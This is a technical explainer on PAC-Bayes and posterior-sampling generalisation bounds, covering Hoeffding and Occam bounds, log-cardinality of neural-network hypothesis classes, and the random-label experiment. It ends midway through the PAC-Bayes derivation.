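# PAC-Bayes and posterior-sampling generalisation bounds, and how they depend on the size of the hypothesis class

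## What does a generalisation bound promise, and what is a randomised learner?

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on how much worse a learned predictor can do on new data than on its training data. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to randomised learners, which learn a probability distribution over many predictors and then draw a predictor from it. Older bounds depend on how many predictors the learner could have produced, or on some other measure of how rich that set is. PAC-Bayes bounds depend instead on how far the learned distribution is from a starting distribution fixed in advance. This difference matters most when the number of possible predictors is enormous, as it is for neural networks.

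### Risk, training error and the gap between them

An example is an object, such as an email, paired with a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". A predictor, or hypothesis, is a function that takes an object and returns a label. A learning algorithm's hypothesis class, H, is the set of predictors it can output, and |H| is the number of predictors in H when H is finite. A neural network with a fixed architecture defines a hypothesis class that contains a predictor for each setting of its weights.

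A loss function scores each prediction between 0 (right) and 1 (as wrong as possible). The most common choice, the zero-one loss, is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The risk of a hypothesis h, written R(h), is its average loss on new examples. Under the zero-one loss, this is the probability of a mistake on the next email. We can't compute the risk directly because we don't know the distribution that future emails come from, but we can compute the training error r(h), the average loss on the n training examples. The generalisation gap is R(h) − r(h), so adding an upper limit on the gap to the training error gives an upper limit on the risk.

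All of this assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and that new examples come from the same distribution. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) illustrates the assumption with medical records. Records of similar patients, collected in one hospital under one protocol, may share a distribution. Blood oxygen readings from a city at high altitude have a different distribution from readings taken at sea level, so a bound computed from one set gives no guarantee for the other.

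Even under that assumption, the sample can be unrepresentative by chance. Ten thousand emails might contain almost none of the messages that a filter gets wrong. A bound therefore comes with a confidence level, 1−δ, where δ is a small number chosen beforehand, such as 0.05. The bound holds for at least a fraction 1−δ of the training sets that the source could have produced. This confidence level is the "probably" in "probably approximately correct" (PAC), a term that Alquier (2024), in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, traces to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work.

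### One fixed predictor: Hoeffding's inequality

The simplest bound concerns a predictor that somebody fixed before drawing the n examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1−δ,

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

Suppose a spam filter is tested on 10,000 newly labelled emails that played no part in its training, and it gets 3% of them wrong. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) is about 0.012. So with probability at least 95% over the draw of these emails, the filter's error rate on future emails from the same source is at most 1.2 percentage points above its rate on the sample, or at most 4.2%. Reducing the failure probability δ to one in a million widens the margin only to 2.6 points, because δ enters through a logarithm. Halving the margin at the same δ takes four times as many emails.

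PAC-Bayes proofs reuse the steps in the proof of this bound. For any t > 0, Hoeffding's inequality proper states that the average of exp(tn(R(h) − r(h))) over random samples is at most exp(nt²/8). Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, then shows that the gap R(h) − r(h) exceeds s with probability at most exp(nt²/8 − nts). Choosing t = 4s minimises this probability bound, giving exp(−2ns²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for s gives the margin above.

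With one example instead of 10,000, the same formula gives a margin of 1.22, and the bound permits an error rate of more than 100%. Such a bound is called vacuous because it is true but adds nothing to the fact that an error rate cannot exceed 100%. A predictor with a vacuous bound may still be excellent. A non-vacuous bound is not always useful, either. An upper bound of 60% on the error rate in a two-class problem is formally non-vacuous, but guessing by coin toss has an expected error rate of 50%.

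### Why choosing on the same data causes trouble

The spam filter's 10,000 emails formed a test set, so the bound was a test-set bound. The same formula does not apply to the training error of a trained predictor, and a small example shows how badly it can fail there.

Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses, independent of the objects, so that every predictor has a risk of exactly one half. Take ten training examples and 1,024 predictors that guess at random, independently of one another. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the risk by the training error plus 0.39. For a predictor fixed in advance, this bound fails only if the predictor makes at most one mistake on the ten examples, which happens about 1% of the time. If a learner instead picks the predictor with the lowest training error, the bound fails whenever any of the 1,024 makes at most one mistake, which happens over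 99.99% of the time. The bound is still as reliable as before for each predictor fixed in advance, but the learner has 1,024 chances to find a misleadingly low training error and selects the lowest.

There are two ways around this. One is to hold some data back from training and use it only as a test set. The other is to prove a bound that holds for every hypothesis in H at the same time, and therefore for whichever one the learner picks. The union bound does this for a finite class. Seeger (2002), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, points out that such a uniform bound must hold even for a "maximally malicious" algorithm, which knows the true distribution and deliberately picks the worst hypothesis with a given training error. Real learners don't do this, which is one reason uniform bounds are so often loose.

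It is hard to get a better practical guarantee of a predictor's performance than one computed from a test set, but the held-out examples cannot be used for training, which hurts most when data are scarce. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) examined that case on artificial classification tasks with roughly 30 to 60 examples, tuning the learners to make their bounds as tight as possible. The sharpest test-set bounds still gave better guarantees than the PAC-Bayes bounds. However, a test-set bound contains no term for the hypothesis class or the training method, so it can certify that a predictor works but does not explain why training on these examples produced one that does. Bounds computed from the training data can help explain this.

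### Randomised predictors, priors and posteriors

A randomised predictor, also called a Gibbs predictor, draws a hypothesis from a probability distribution Q over H and predicts with it. In Seeger's version, the predictor makes a fresh draw for every new object. The predictor's risk is the average of R(h) over Q, its training error is the average of r(h) over Q, and the basic PAC-Bayes bounds limit the difference between these two averages. If the predictor instead draws one hypothesis and keeps it, a bound on the average does not rule out a bad draw, so that case needs a separate bound.

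A third option is to let all the hypotheses vote, weighted by Q. With two classes and the zero-one loss, the vote misclassifies an object only if hypotheses with at least half of Q's weight misclassify it, so its error rate is at most twice that of the randomised predictor. Seeger remarks that in practice the vote often does better than the randomised predictor, so the factor of two is often pessimistic.

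PAC-Bayes takes the terms "prior" and "posterior" from Bayesian statistics but defines them more loosely. The prior, P, is any distribution over H fixed before anyone sees the data used in the bound. The posterior, Q, is any distribution over H chosen after seeing them. In Bayesian statistics, the prior expresses belief about which hypothesis is true, Bayes' rule determines the posterior, and the conclusions can be wrong if the model's assumptions are wrong. A PAC-Bayes bound doesn't require the prior to express a belief or the posterior to follow Bayes' rule. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) describes the guarantee as "independent of any truth of the prior". For example, a prior that favours filters which mark every message as spam would be unreasonable as a belief, but the bound would still hold at its stated confidence. It would just be large for any posterior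 that concentrated on sensible filters. Seeger therefore distinguishes the modelling assumptions, which guide the design of the classifier and which one hopes will make the bound small, from the assumption of independent draws, which is the only one the bound needs to be valid.

The Bayesian posterior, which is the prior conditioned on the data, is one of many permitted choices of Q. Posterior sampling draws a single hypothesis from it. In the simplest form, the learner discards every hypothesis that makes a mistake on the training set and draws from the rest, called the consistent set, in proportion to their prior probability.

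### Entropy and KL divergence on four hypotheses

A PAC-Bayes bound depends on how far Q has moved from P, measured by a quantity from information theory that is closely related to entropy. The entropy of a distribution Q is the average of ln(1/Q(h)) over draws from Q, and it measures how uncertain the outcome of a draw is. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat; dividing by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts nats to bits. The maximum entropy is ln|H|, the log-cardinality of the class, which a uniform distribution reaches. For four hypotheses this is ln 4, about 1.39 nats or 2 bits. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues recall Claude Shannon's interpretation that entropy in bits is, to within one bit, the shortest average length of a code that identifies the outcome.

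The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions:

KL(Q‖P) = the average over Q of ln( Q(h)/P(h) ).

It is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. The table gives its value in nats for four posteriors on the hypotheses h₁ to h₄, first against an even prior and then against a tilted prior with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛.

| Posterior Q | KL from the even prior | KL from the tilted prior |
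|---|---|---|
| ¼ on each | 0 | 0.17 |
| ½ on h₁, ½ on h₂ | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| all on h₁ | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| all on h₄ | 1.39 | 2.08 |

Under the even prior, the divergence is ln 4 for a posterior concentrated on any single hypothesis, and half that for a posterior split evenly between two. Under the tilted prior, it depends on which hypotheses the posterior favours, and is low for h₁ and high for h₄. In general, a posterior concentrated on a single hypothesis h has divergence ln(1/P(h)). For posterior sampling from a consistent set, the divergence is ln(1/p), where p is the prior probability of the whole set, so a large set of acceptable hypotheses keeps the divergence low even if each one is improbable.

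The order of the arguments in KL(Q‖P) matters. The divergence is infinite if Q gives weight to a hypothesis that P ruled out, but dropping a hypothesis that P allowed adds only a finite amount. The practical advice is therefore never to give prior probability zero to anything the learner might output. Andreas Maurer, a mathematician who later sharpened the PAC-Bayes theorem, interprets KL(Q‖P) as the information gained in specialising from P to Q, which normally comes from the training sample.

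The PAC-Bayes theorem replaces the ln|H| term in a finite-class bound with this divergence. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, McAllester's 2003 version bounds the gap at about 0.076 when the divergence is 100 nats, but is vacuous when the divergence is 20,000 nats.

These bounds also use KL divergence to compare two error rates. Here kl(q, p) is the divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability q and one that lands heads with probability p. The Chernoff test-set bound, as Foong and colleagues state it, is kl(r(h), R(h)) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n. For the spam filter with 3% errors on 10,000 emails, it lowers the limit on the risk from Hoeffding's 4.2% to 3.4%. It is tighter because an error rate near zero fluctuates less than one near a half, which Hoeffding's inequality ignores. The sharpest method for the zero-one loss works directly with the binomial distribution of the number of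 mistakes and gives about 3.3%.

### Where the bounds came from

The idea of trading fit against simplicity, measured by description length, is older than PAC-Bayes. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues trace this line of work back to Jorma Rissanen's minimum description length principle. Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997) gave the first PAC guarantee for a Bayesian-style learner in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator*. Shawe-Taylor's later lecture slides, *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, describe the result as a bound based on the volume of a sphere that fits inside the consistent set. The bound still depended on the dimension of the space.

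A year later, *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1998) proved two results that made the prior explicit. The first covers every hypothesis in a countable class, with a margin that grows with ln(1/P(h)). The second covers a learner that draws a hypothesis from a subset of the class in proportion to the prior. *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (McAllester, 1999) extended the second result to arbitrary posteriors, including those over continuous parameters such as network weights. McAllester's 2003 paper gave a stronger result with a simpler proof, an improvement he credits to Robert Schapire.

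Later work mostly tightened the bounds. John Langford and Matthias Seeger replaced the square-root form with one based on kl(q, p), which is much tighter when the training error is low, and Seeger applied it to Gaussian process classifiers on a handwritten-digit task. In 2004, Maurer's *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* reduced a leftover term in the bound from ln(2n) to ln(2√n). At 10,000 examples, this lowers the failure probability for the same bound from 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 10,000.

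Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, developed a family of bounds with an adjustable parameter. Foong and colleagues later proved that, for any fixed dataset, the best member of that family is at least as tight as any bound the standard proof technique can give. But the best parameter value depends on the data, and choosing it after seeing the data invalidates the guarantee unless the bound includes an extra term to account for the choice. Alquier (2024) thought that many of the powerful techniques in Catoni's book were still largely ignored.

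## Why does class size enter only as a logarithm, and how large is that logarithm for a network?

Each extra hypothesis in a class adds another chance that a bad hypothesis will fit the training data well. But the probability that any particular bad hypothesis does so shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows, so a little extra data offsets a huge increase in the class size |H|. The bound for a finite class therefore contains ln|H| rather than |H|. For a neural network, even ln|H| is in the millions.

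### From one bad hypothesis to a whole class

The derivation is simplest for a learner that always finds a hypothesis with no training errors. A hypothesis is bad if its risk exceeds a fixed tolerance ε. A bad hypothesis gets each example right with probability below 1−ε. Because the examples are independent, it gets all n of them right with probability below (1−ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). With a tolerance of 5% and 1,000 examples, e^(−εn) is about 2 × 10⁻²².

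That figure applies to one hypothesis fixed in advance. The learner can go wrong if any bad hypothesis in H fits the whole training set. The union bound is the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. H contains at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that one or more of them fit all n examples is at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

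ε = ( ln|H| + ln(1/δ) ) / n.

With probability at least 1−δ, then, every hypothesis in H that makes no training errors has a risk of at most this ε.

For a million hypotheses, ln|H| is 13.8. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the limit on the risk is 1.7%. Squaring the size of the class, to a trillion, doubles ln|H| to 27.6 and raises the limit to 3.1%. Even a class of 10¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, has a limit of 23%.

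The number of examples needed grows with ln |H| because the failure probability scales with |H| and falls by a factor of e^ε with each further example. Doubling the class therefore requires ln 2/ε more examples, or about 14 at a tolerance of 5%, whether the class grows from ten hypotheses to twenty or from 10¹⁰⁰ to twice that.

The union bound holds however the hypotheses are related. It is exact when no two bad hypotheses can fit the same training set, and loose when many bad hypotheses make nearly the same predictions and so tend to fit the same training sets.

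### The square-root version for non-zero training error

Most learners leave some training errors, and then the argument uses Hoeffding's inequality in place of (1−ε)ⁿ. For one fixed hypothesis, Hoeffding's margin can be set so that it fails with any chosen probability. Giving each hypothesis a failure probability of δ/|H| makes the total at most δ. So with probability at least 1−δ, every h in H satisfies

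R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

This raises the margin from 0.39 to 0.70 for the learner that picked the best of 1,024 random guessers on ten coin-toss labels. A guesser with no training errors then has a risk bound of 70%, which is above its true risk of 50%.

Guaranteeing a small margin takes many more examples if the bound must allow for training errors. For a class of a million hypotheses at 95% confidence, a margin of one percentage point takes about 1,700 examples if the training error is zero, but about 84,000 under the square-root bound. The number of examples grows in proportion to 1/ε in the first case and 1/ε² in the second, where ε is the margin.

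### Unequal shares and the Occam bound

Nothing in the proof requires the hypotheses to have equal shares of δ. If h receives the share P(h)δ, where the numbers P(h) add up to at most 1, the failure probabilities still add up to at most δ. The result is the Occam bound: with probability at least 1−δ, every h satisfies

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

P must be a prior, because Hoeffding's inequality needs a failure probability that does not depend on the sample. A uniform prior has P(h) = 1/|H|, so the term ln(1/P(h)) equals ln|H|. An uneven prior lowers this term for some hypotheses and raises it for others, and the changes can differ greatly in size. Suppose a class has a million hypotheses and the prior divides half its mass equally among ten of them and the other half equally among the rest. The term falls from 13.8 to 3.0 nats for each of the ten, and rises by only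 0.7, to 14.5, for each of the others.

The class can now be infinite, as long as its members can be listed. A learner can also choose the size of its class after seeing the data. For example, networks with w units per layer can get a share 1/(w(w+1)) of the prior mass, since these shares add up to 1 over all widths w = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Allowing any width then adds ln(w(w+1)) to the bound's complexity term, which comes to only 12.5 nats at a width of 512. The weights add far more.

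McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, gives a version that covers zero and non-zero training error together. For every h, and for the best choice of a number λ above ½,

R(h) ≤ ( r(h) + λ(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n ) / ( 1 − 1/(2λ) ).

His proof replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a Chernoff bound, whose margin shrinks as the risk does. At zero training error, the best λ is 1, and the resulting risk bound is twice the one from the direct derivation above. With 3% training error, 10,000 examples and a uniform prior on a million hypotheses, the best λ is about 3.5. The risk bound is then 4.2%, compared with 5.9% from the square-root form.

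A prior can also come from a fixed binary code for the hypotheses in which no codeword is the beginning of another. If |h| is the length in bits of the codeword for h, Kraft's inequality implies that the numbers 2^(−|h|) add up to at most 1, so P(h) = 2^(−|h|) is a valid prior. Then ln(1/P(h)) is |h| ln 2, the description length of h in nats. On 10,000 examples, a hypothesis that takes 800 bits to write down has a margin of 0.17, and one that takes 8,000 bits has a margin of 0.53.

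If we ignore the small δ term, the margin is below 1 only if the description is shorter than 2/ln 2, or about 2.9, bits per training example. With 50,000 examples, that limit is about 18 kilobytes. For a margin of 0.1, the limit drops to roughly 180 bytes.

### Classes for which the logarithm is necessary

The union bound is crude, but for some classes even a better proof cannot remove the logarithm. Suppose H contains every way of giving each of d objects one of two labels. Then |H| = 2^d and ln|H| = d ln 2.

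Suppose d fair coin tosses determined the true labels. The training labels then give no information about the labels of the other objects, so any learner is wrong on half of the unseen objects on average. If all d objects are equally likely, a given object is missing from n examples with probability (1 − 1/d)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−n/d). The expected risk is therefore about ½e^(−n/d). It is still 18% when n = d, and reducing it to 10% takes about 1.6d examples. The union bound, again without the δ term, guarantees 10% after about 6.9d examples.

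A less even distribution of examples shows that the dependence on ε is also right. Suppose one object accounts for most of the draws and the other d−1 objects share a total probability of 4ε. After about 0.17(d−1)/ε examples, any learner still has an expected risk of around ε. Apart from its δ term, the union bound requires 0.69d/ε examples, which is about four times as many. So no bound that depends on the class only through |H| can replace the logarithm with a term of smaller order.

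Other classes of the same size can be much easier to learn. For rules that compare one number with a threshold, for example, ln|H| overstates the difficulty. Whether a network's predictors are more like thresholds or arbitrary labellings is therefore an empirical question, and the random-label experiment below provides direct evidence on it.

### Counting the predictors in a network

A computer stores each weight of a network in a fixed number of bits. If a network has p weights, or parameters, of b bits each, a complete setting of the weights takes bp bits. There are 2^(bp) such settings, so the architecture defines at most 2^(bp) predictors, and

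ln|H| ≤ bp ln 2.

McAllester obtains the same cost from the Occam bound by taking a uniform prior over the settings.

The count is an upper limit because different weight settings can compute the same function. For example, reordering the hidden units of a layer leaves the output unchanged if their connections move with them. For a network with one hidden layer of 512 units and 1.2 million 16-bit weights, this symmetry removes about 2,700 nats from a total of 13.4 million, or 0.02%.

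Precision matters as much as the number of parameters. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, recall the textbook example of rules that classify a point x by the sign of sin(αx), where α is the only parameter. If α can be any real number, these rules can produce every labelling of a well-chosen set of points, however large the set. If α has only 16 bits, there are at most 65,536 rules, so they cannot produce every labelling of more than 16 points.

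*Basics of generalization theory*, a chapter of Princeton lecture notes on deep learning, gives the example of a trained network whose p weights can be rounded to 8 bits with little loss of training performance. The finite-class bound then applies to the rounded network, with |H| at most 2^(8p). For weights that remain real numbers, the chapter uses a cover, a finite set of weight vectors such that every permitted vector lies close to one of them. If nearby vectors have nearly equal losses, a union bound over the cover is enough. The number of points in a cover grows exponentially with p, so its logarithm is again proportional to p, times the logarithm of the required resolution.

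For a given precision, the log-cardinality is linear in the number of parameters. It is roughly quadratic in the network's width, because two adjacent layers of w units have w² connections between them. It grows more slowly with width when many of the parameters are in the first or last layer. For example, a network with 2,352 inputs, three hidden layers of 512 units and ten output classes has 1.74 million parameters. Doubling its width quadruples the connections between hidden layers but only doubles those from the inputs, so the total grows by a factor of 2.6, to 4.52 million.

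For 16-bit weights, ln|H| is about 11.1p, so the square-root bound on the gap, without the δ term, is √(5.55p/n). This falls to 0.1 at about 555 examples per parameter. For a learner with zero training error, the faster version still requires about 111 examples per parameter to guarantee a risk of at most 10%. Even with a single bit per weight, the square-root bound requires about 35 examples per parameter to reach 0.1.

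The table compares these requirements with three standard image collections. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour images in ten classes, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The parameter counts for the CIFAR-10 networks come from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). Unlike the fully connected networks, Inception and AlexNet are convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters across the whole image.

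| Network and training set | Parameters | Training examples | ln\|H\| at 16 bits (nats) | Examples needed for a gap of 0.1 | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, MNIST | 7,850 | 60,000 | 87,000 | 4.4 million | 0.85 |
| One hidden layer of 100 units, MNIST | 79,510 | 60,000 | 882,000 | 44 million | 2.7 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 1,209,866 | 50,000 | 13.4 million | 671 million | 11.6 |
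| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 1,387,786 | 50,000 | 15.4 million | 770 million | 12.4 |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 1,649,402 | 50,000 | 18.3 million | 915 million | 13.5 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 1,735,178 | 50,000 | 19.2 million | 962 million | 13.9 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | about 24 million | 1,281,167 | 266 million | 13 billion | 10.2 |

A gap can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous in every row except the first, which is a linear classifier with no hidden layer. The confidence level barely affects this, because at δ = 0.05 the term ln(1/δ) is about 3 nats, which is negligible beside even the smallest entry for ln|H|.

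The bound also ranks the CIFAR-10 networks badly. Of the four, the network with one hidden layer has the lowest bound but the largest actual gap. Zhang and colleagues trained all four to 100% training accuracy without regularisation (extra measures that discourage overfitting). The one-hidden-layer network got 50.5% of the test images right, while the small Inception network, with a third more parameters, got 85.8%. The estimated gaps are about 49 and 14 percentage points. Reducing the number of parameters lowers the bound whether or not the smaller class suits the task.

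A sparse network can be described more briefly. In McAllester's example of the Occam bound, the description lists only the position and value of each non-zero weight. For a network with a million 16-bit weights, of which 10,000 are non-zero, this shortens the description from 11.1 million nats to about 249,000. Each listed weight takes 24.9 nats instead of 11.1 because its position has to be included. On 50,000 examples the margin is 1.6, which is still vacuous but far closer to 1.

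### The random-label experiment

An experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2016 ruled out making the bound useful by measuring the class more carefully. A more careful measure could have helped because the count 2^(bp) might greatly overestimate what a network can do. Many weight settings may compute similar functions, and training may reach only a small part of the class.

They took standard networks and replaced every training label with a random one. They left the images, the architectures and the settings of the training algorithm unchanged. The algorithm was stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss on a few examples at a time. For the CIFAR-10 runs, they used no weight decay (a penalty on large weights), no dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and no other explicit regularisation. Random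 labels have no pattern to learn, so a class with limited capacity should have been unable to fit them.

| Network, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
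| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Batch normalisation, which the second network lacks, rescales the signals between layers during training. All five networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but their test accuracy was about 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes. Training on random labels took longer than training on true labels, but only by a small constant factor.

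Inception V3 reached 95.20% training accuracy on ImageNet's more than a million images and 1,000 classes when the labels were random. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. With the true labels and no regularisation, its test accuracy was 59.80%.

The team also tried corrupting only some of the labels. The networks still fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while the test error rose steadily towards 90%. The networks also fitted images with shuffled pixels and images replaced with Gaussian noise. They started fitting the noise images sooner than real images with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do.

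Regularisation did little to stop the networks from fitting random labels. With weight decay and dropout, Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels, though on CIFAR-10 the small AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels. On the true ImageNet labels, using all the regularisers raised test accuracy substantially, from 59.80% to 77.84%, but the unregularised network was already far better than chance.

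The same paper constructs a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights that can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of dimension d. The first d weights project the inputs onto a line so that no two land on the same point. Each of the n hidden units has a threshold just before one of these points and outputs zero for all points before that threshold. The output weights can then be set in order along the line, each giving its point the right label without changing the output at earlier points. For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, with n = 50,000 and d = 2,352, this takes about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the experiment's smallest network. The construction proves only that suitable weights exist, but the experiment shows that ordinary training finds such weights in ordinary architectures.

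### Why no bound for the whole architecture can be small

Suppose that, with high probability, R(h) − r(h) ≤ B for every network h of some architecture, where B depends only on the architecture, n and δ. Because the data source is unknown in advance, this bound has to hold for every source. One such source pairs images like those in CIFAR-10 with uniformly random labels. Every predictor then has a risk of 0.9, yet training reaches zero error on the sample, so B must be at least 0.9. B does not depend on the labels, so it is also at least 0.9 for the true labels, where the small Inception network's actual gap is about 0.14.

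A better proof cannot avoid this, because B is already as small as the worst network allows. The random labels also cannot count as one of the rare unlucky samples that δ permits, since the networks routinely fit such labels.

Counting only the predictors that training can reach does not help either. Suppose training can produce K different labellings of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. There are 10^50,000 possible labellings, so a uniformly random one is among those K with probability K/10^50,000. If ln K were half of its maximum, this probability would be 10^(−25,000), and nobody would ever see a network fit random labels. Networks fit them easily, so ln K must be close to its maximum, which is n ln 10 for n images. Replacing ln|H| with n ln 10 in the square-root bound gives a margin of √(ln 10 / 2), or 1.07, for any number of examples. Sterkenburg and colleagues draw the same conclusion about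 this "effective" class. They argue that if it were small, the networks' training error on random labels would have been high, like their error on new random labels.

The same problem affects the standard measures that replace ln|H| for infinite classes. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the largest number of objects on which the class can produce every two-way labelling. Rademacher complexity measures how well, on average, the best member of the class matches random labels on the training objects. Zhang and colleagues observe that a class that fits random labels perfectly has a Rademacher complexity of about 1, the largest possible value. They extend the argument to uniform stability, a property of the training algorithm rather than the class, which limits how much the output can change when one training example changes. Uniform stability does not depend on the labels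 either, so it cannot distinguish true labels from random ones.

Noisy labels create a related difficulty, which Sterkenburg and colleagues take from work on kernel machines, an older family of flexible predictors. If label noise means that even the best possible predictor has a risk of q, then any predictor with zero training error has a generalisation gap of at least q, however large the training set. For random labels on ten classes, q is 90%. With 2% label noise, a gap of 2 points would be acceptable, so this argument matters only when the noise is heavy.

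None of this contradicts the finite-class theorem, which also holds for networks. The theorem guarantees a small gap only when ln|H| is small compared with n, but a large class can still do well on the particular sources of data that occur in practice.

### What the Occam bound can do that the count cannot

The argument against B assumes that every network of an architecture has the same margin. The Occam bound gives different networks different margins, so a network that memorised random labels can have a vacuous bound while another of the same architecture has a useful one. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) uses this point to dispute the title of the 2016 paper. He argues that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation, because bounds based on a prior do not penalise a class for containing hypotheses that fit noise.

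The Occam bound rightly gives no assurance about a network that has memorised random labels. At most 2^L codewords can have L bits or fewer, so short descriptions can cover only a tiny fraction of the 10ⁿ ways to label n images in ten classes. Nearly every random labelling therefore requires a description of about 3.3 bits per image or more, which is above the 2.9 bits per example at which the square-root bound becomes vacuous. True labels have regularities, and a network that exploits them may have a much shorter description. This is not guaranteed, however, and writing out the network's weights at 16 bits each gives the numbers in the table again. Wilson proposes using the size of a compressed file of the trained model as the description length.

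Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that the simplicity of individual predictors can explain generalisation. Description length depends on the code, so the same predictor can have a short description under one code and a long one under another. They also point out that a small class can consist entirely of complicated predictors without weakening the finite-class guarantee. They know of no theorem that links good generalisation to a measure of an individual model's simplicity that doesn't depend on choices such as the code.

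The Occam bound applies to individual hypotheses and holds for any code fixed before the data, even one that gives its shortest codewords to the most convoluted networks. A short description limits the generalisation gap because few hypotheses can have one, which makes it unlikely that any of them fits the data by luck. The bound does not imply that simple predictors are more likely to be right. Whether a trained network has a short description under a code chosen beforehand depends on the network, the code and the data, and has to be checked case by case.

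## How is a PAC-Bayes bound derived, and where does the class size go?

The Occam bound assigns each hypothesis a share of the failure probability, so it gives no guarantee for a hypothesis with prior probability zero. A smooth prior over real-valued network weights gives every individual setting of the weights probability zero. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem by giving a guarantee for a distribution Q over hypotheses instead of a single hypothesis. The proof needs only one tool beyond those used to prove the Hoeffding bound.

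Below, R(Q) and r(Q) stand for the risk and training error of the randomised predictor.

### The proof

This version follows Alquier, who takes it from a 2003 preprint by Olivier Catoni. It starts from Hoeffding's inequality for one fixed hypothesis h. For any t > 0, the average of exp(tn(R(h) − r(h))) over random samples is at most exp(nt²/8).

Now average this quantity over the prior as well. For a given sample, let

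M = the average over P of exp( tn(R(h) − r(h)) ).

Each h satisfies Hoeffding's inequality, and P does not depend on the sample, so we can swap the averages over P and over samples. The average of M over samples is therefore also at most exp(nt²/8). This step fails if someone chooses the prior after looking at the data. By Markov's inequality, M is then at most exp(nt²/8)/δ with probability at least 1−δ.

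The new tool is the change-of-measure inequality, which turns a statement about the prior into one about any posterior. For any bounded function f on the hypotheses and any distribution Q,

the average of f over Q ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln( the average of e^f over P ).

To prove it, define a distribution G by G(h) = P(h)e^(f(h))/Z, where Z is the average of e^f over P. Writing out the divergence of Q from G gives

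KL(Q‖G) = KL(Q‖P) − (the average of f over Q) + ln Z.

A KL divergence is never negative, so rearranging gives the inequality, with equality when Q = G. The general result is named after Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan, who published it in 1976, though Alquier found the finite case in the exercises of a 1959 textbook by Solomon Kullback.

Setting f(h) = tn(R(h) − r(h)) makes the last term ln M. With probability at least 1−δ, then, tn(R(Q) − r(Q)) is at most KL(Q‖P) + nt²/8 + ln(1/δ), and dividing by tn gives

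R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + t/8 + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / (tn).

The bound holds for every Q at once because the proof uses probability only to bound M, which does not depend on Q. If M is small for the observed sample, the remaining steps are algebra and hold for any Q, even one chosen by an adversary who has seen the data. The proof therefore has to rule out only one unlucky event, that M is large, rather than a separate event for each hypothesis as the union bound does.

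The penalty for choosing a misleading hypothesis comes from the prior weights inside M. Take the earlier example of 1,024 random guessers and ten coin-toss labels. A guesser with no mistakes has a gap of one half, so with t = 1 its exponential is e⁵, or about 148. But its weight in M is only 1/1,024, so it adds about 0.14 to M. A posterior concentrated on that guesser gives it full weight, and the divergence of that posterior from the prior is ln 1,024, or about 6.9 nats.

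### Choosing t

The bound is smallest at t = √(8K/n), where K = KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ). The margin is then √(K/(2n)), which is the Occam margin with KL(Q‖P) in place of ln(1/P(h)). But the proof requires t to be fixed before the data are drawn, and KL(Q‖P) usually depends on the data.

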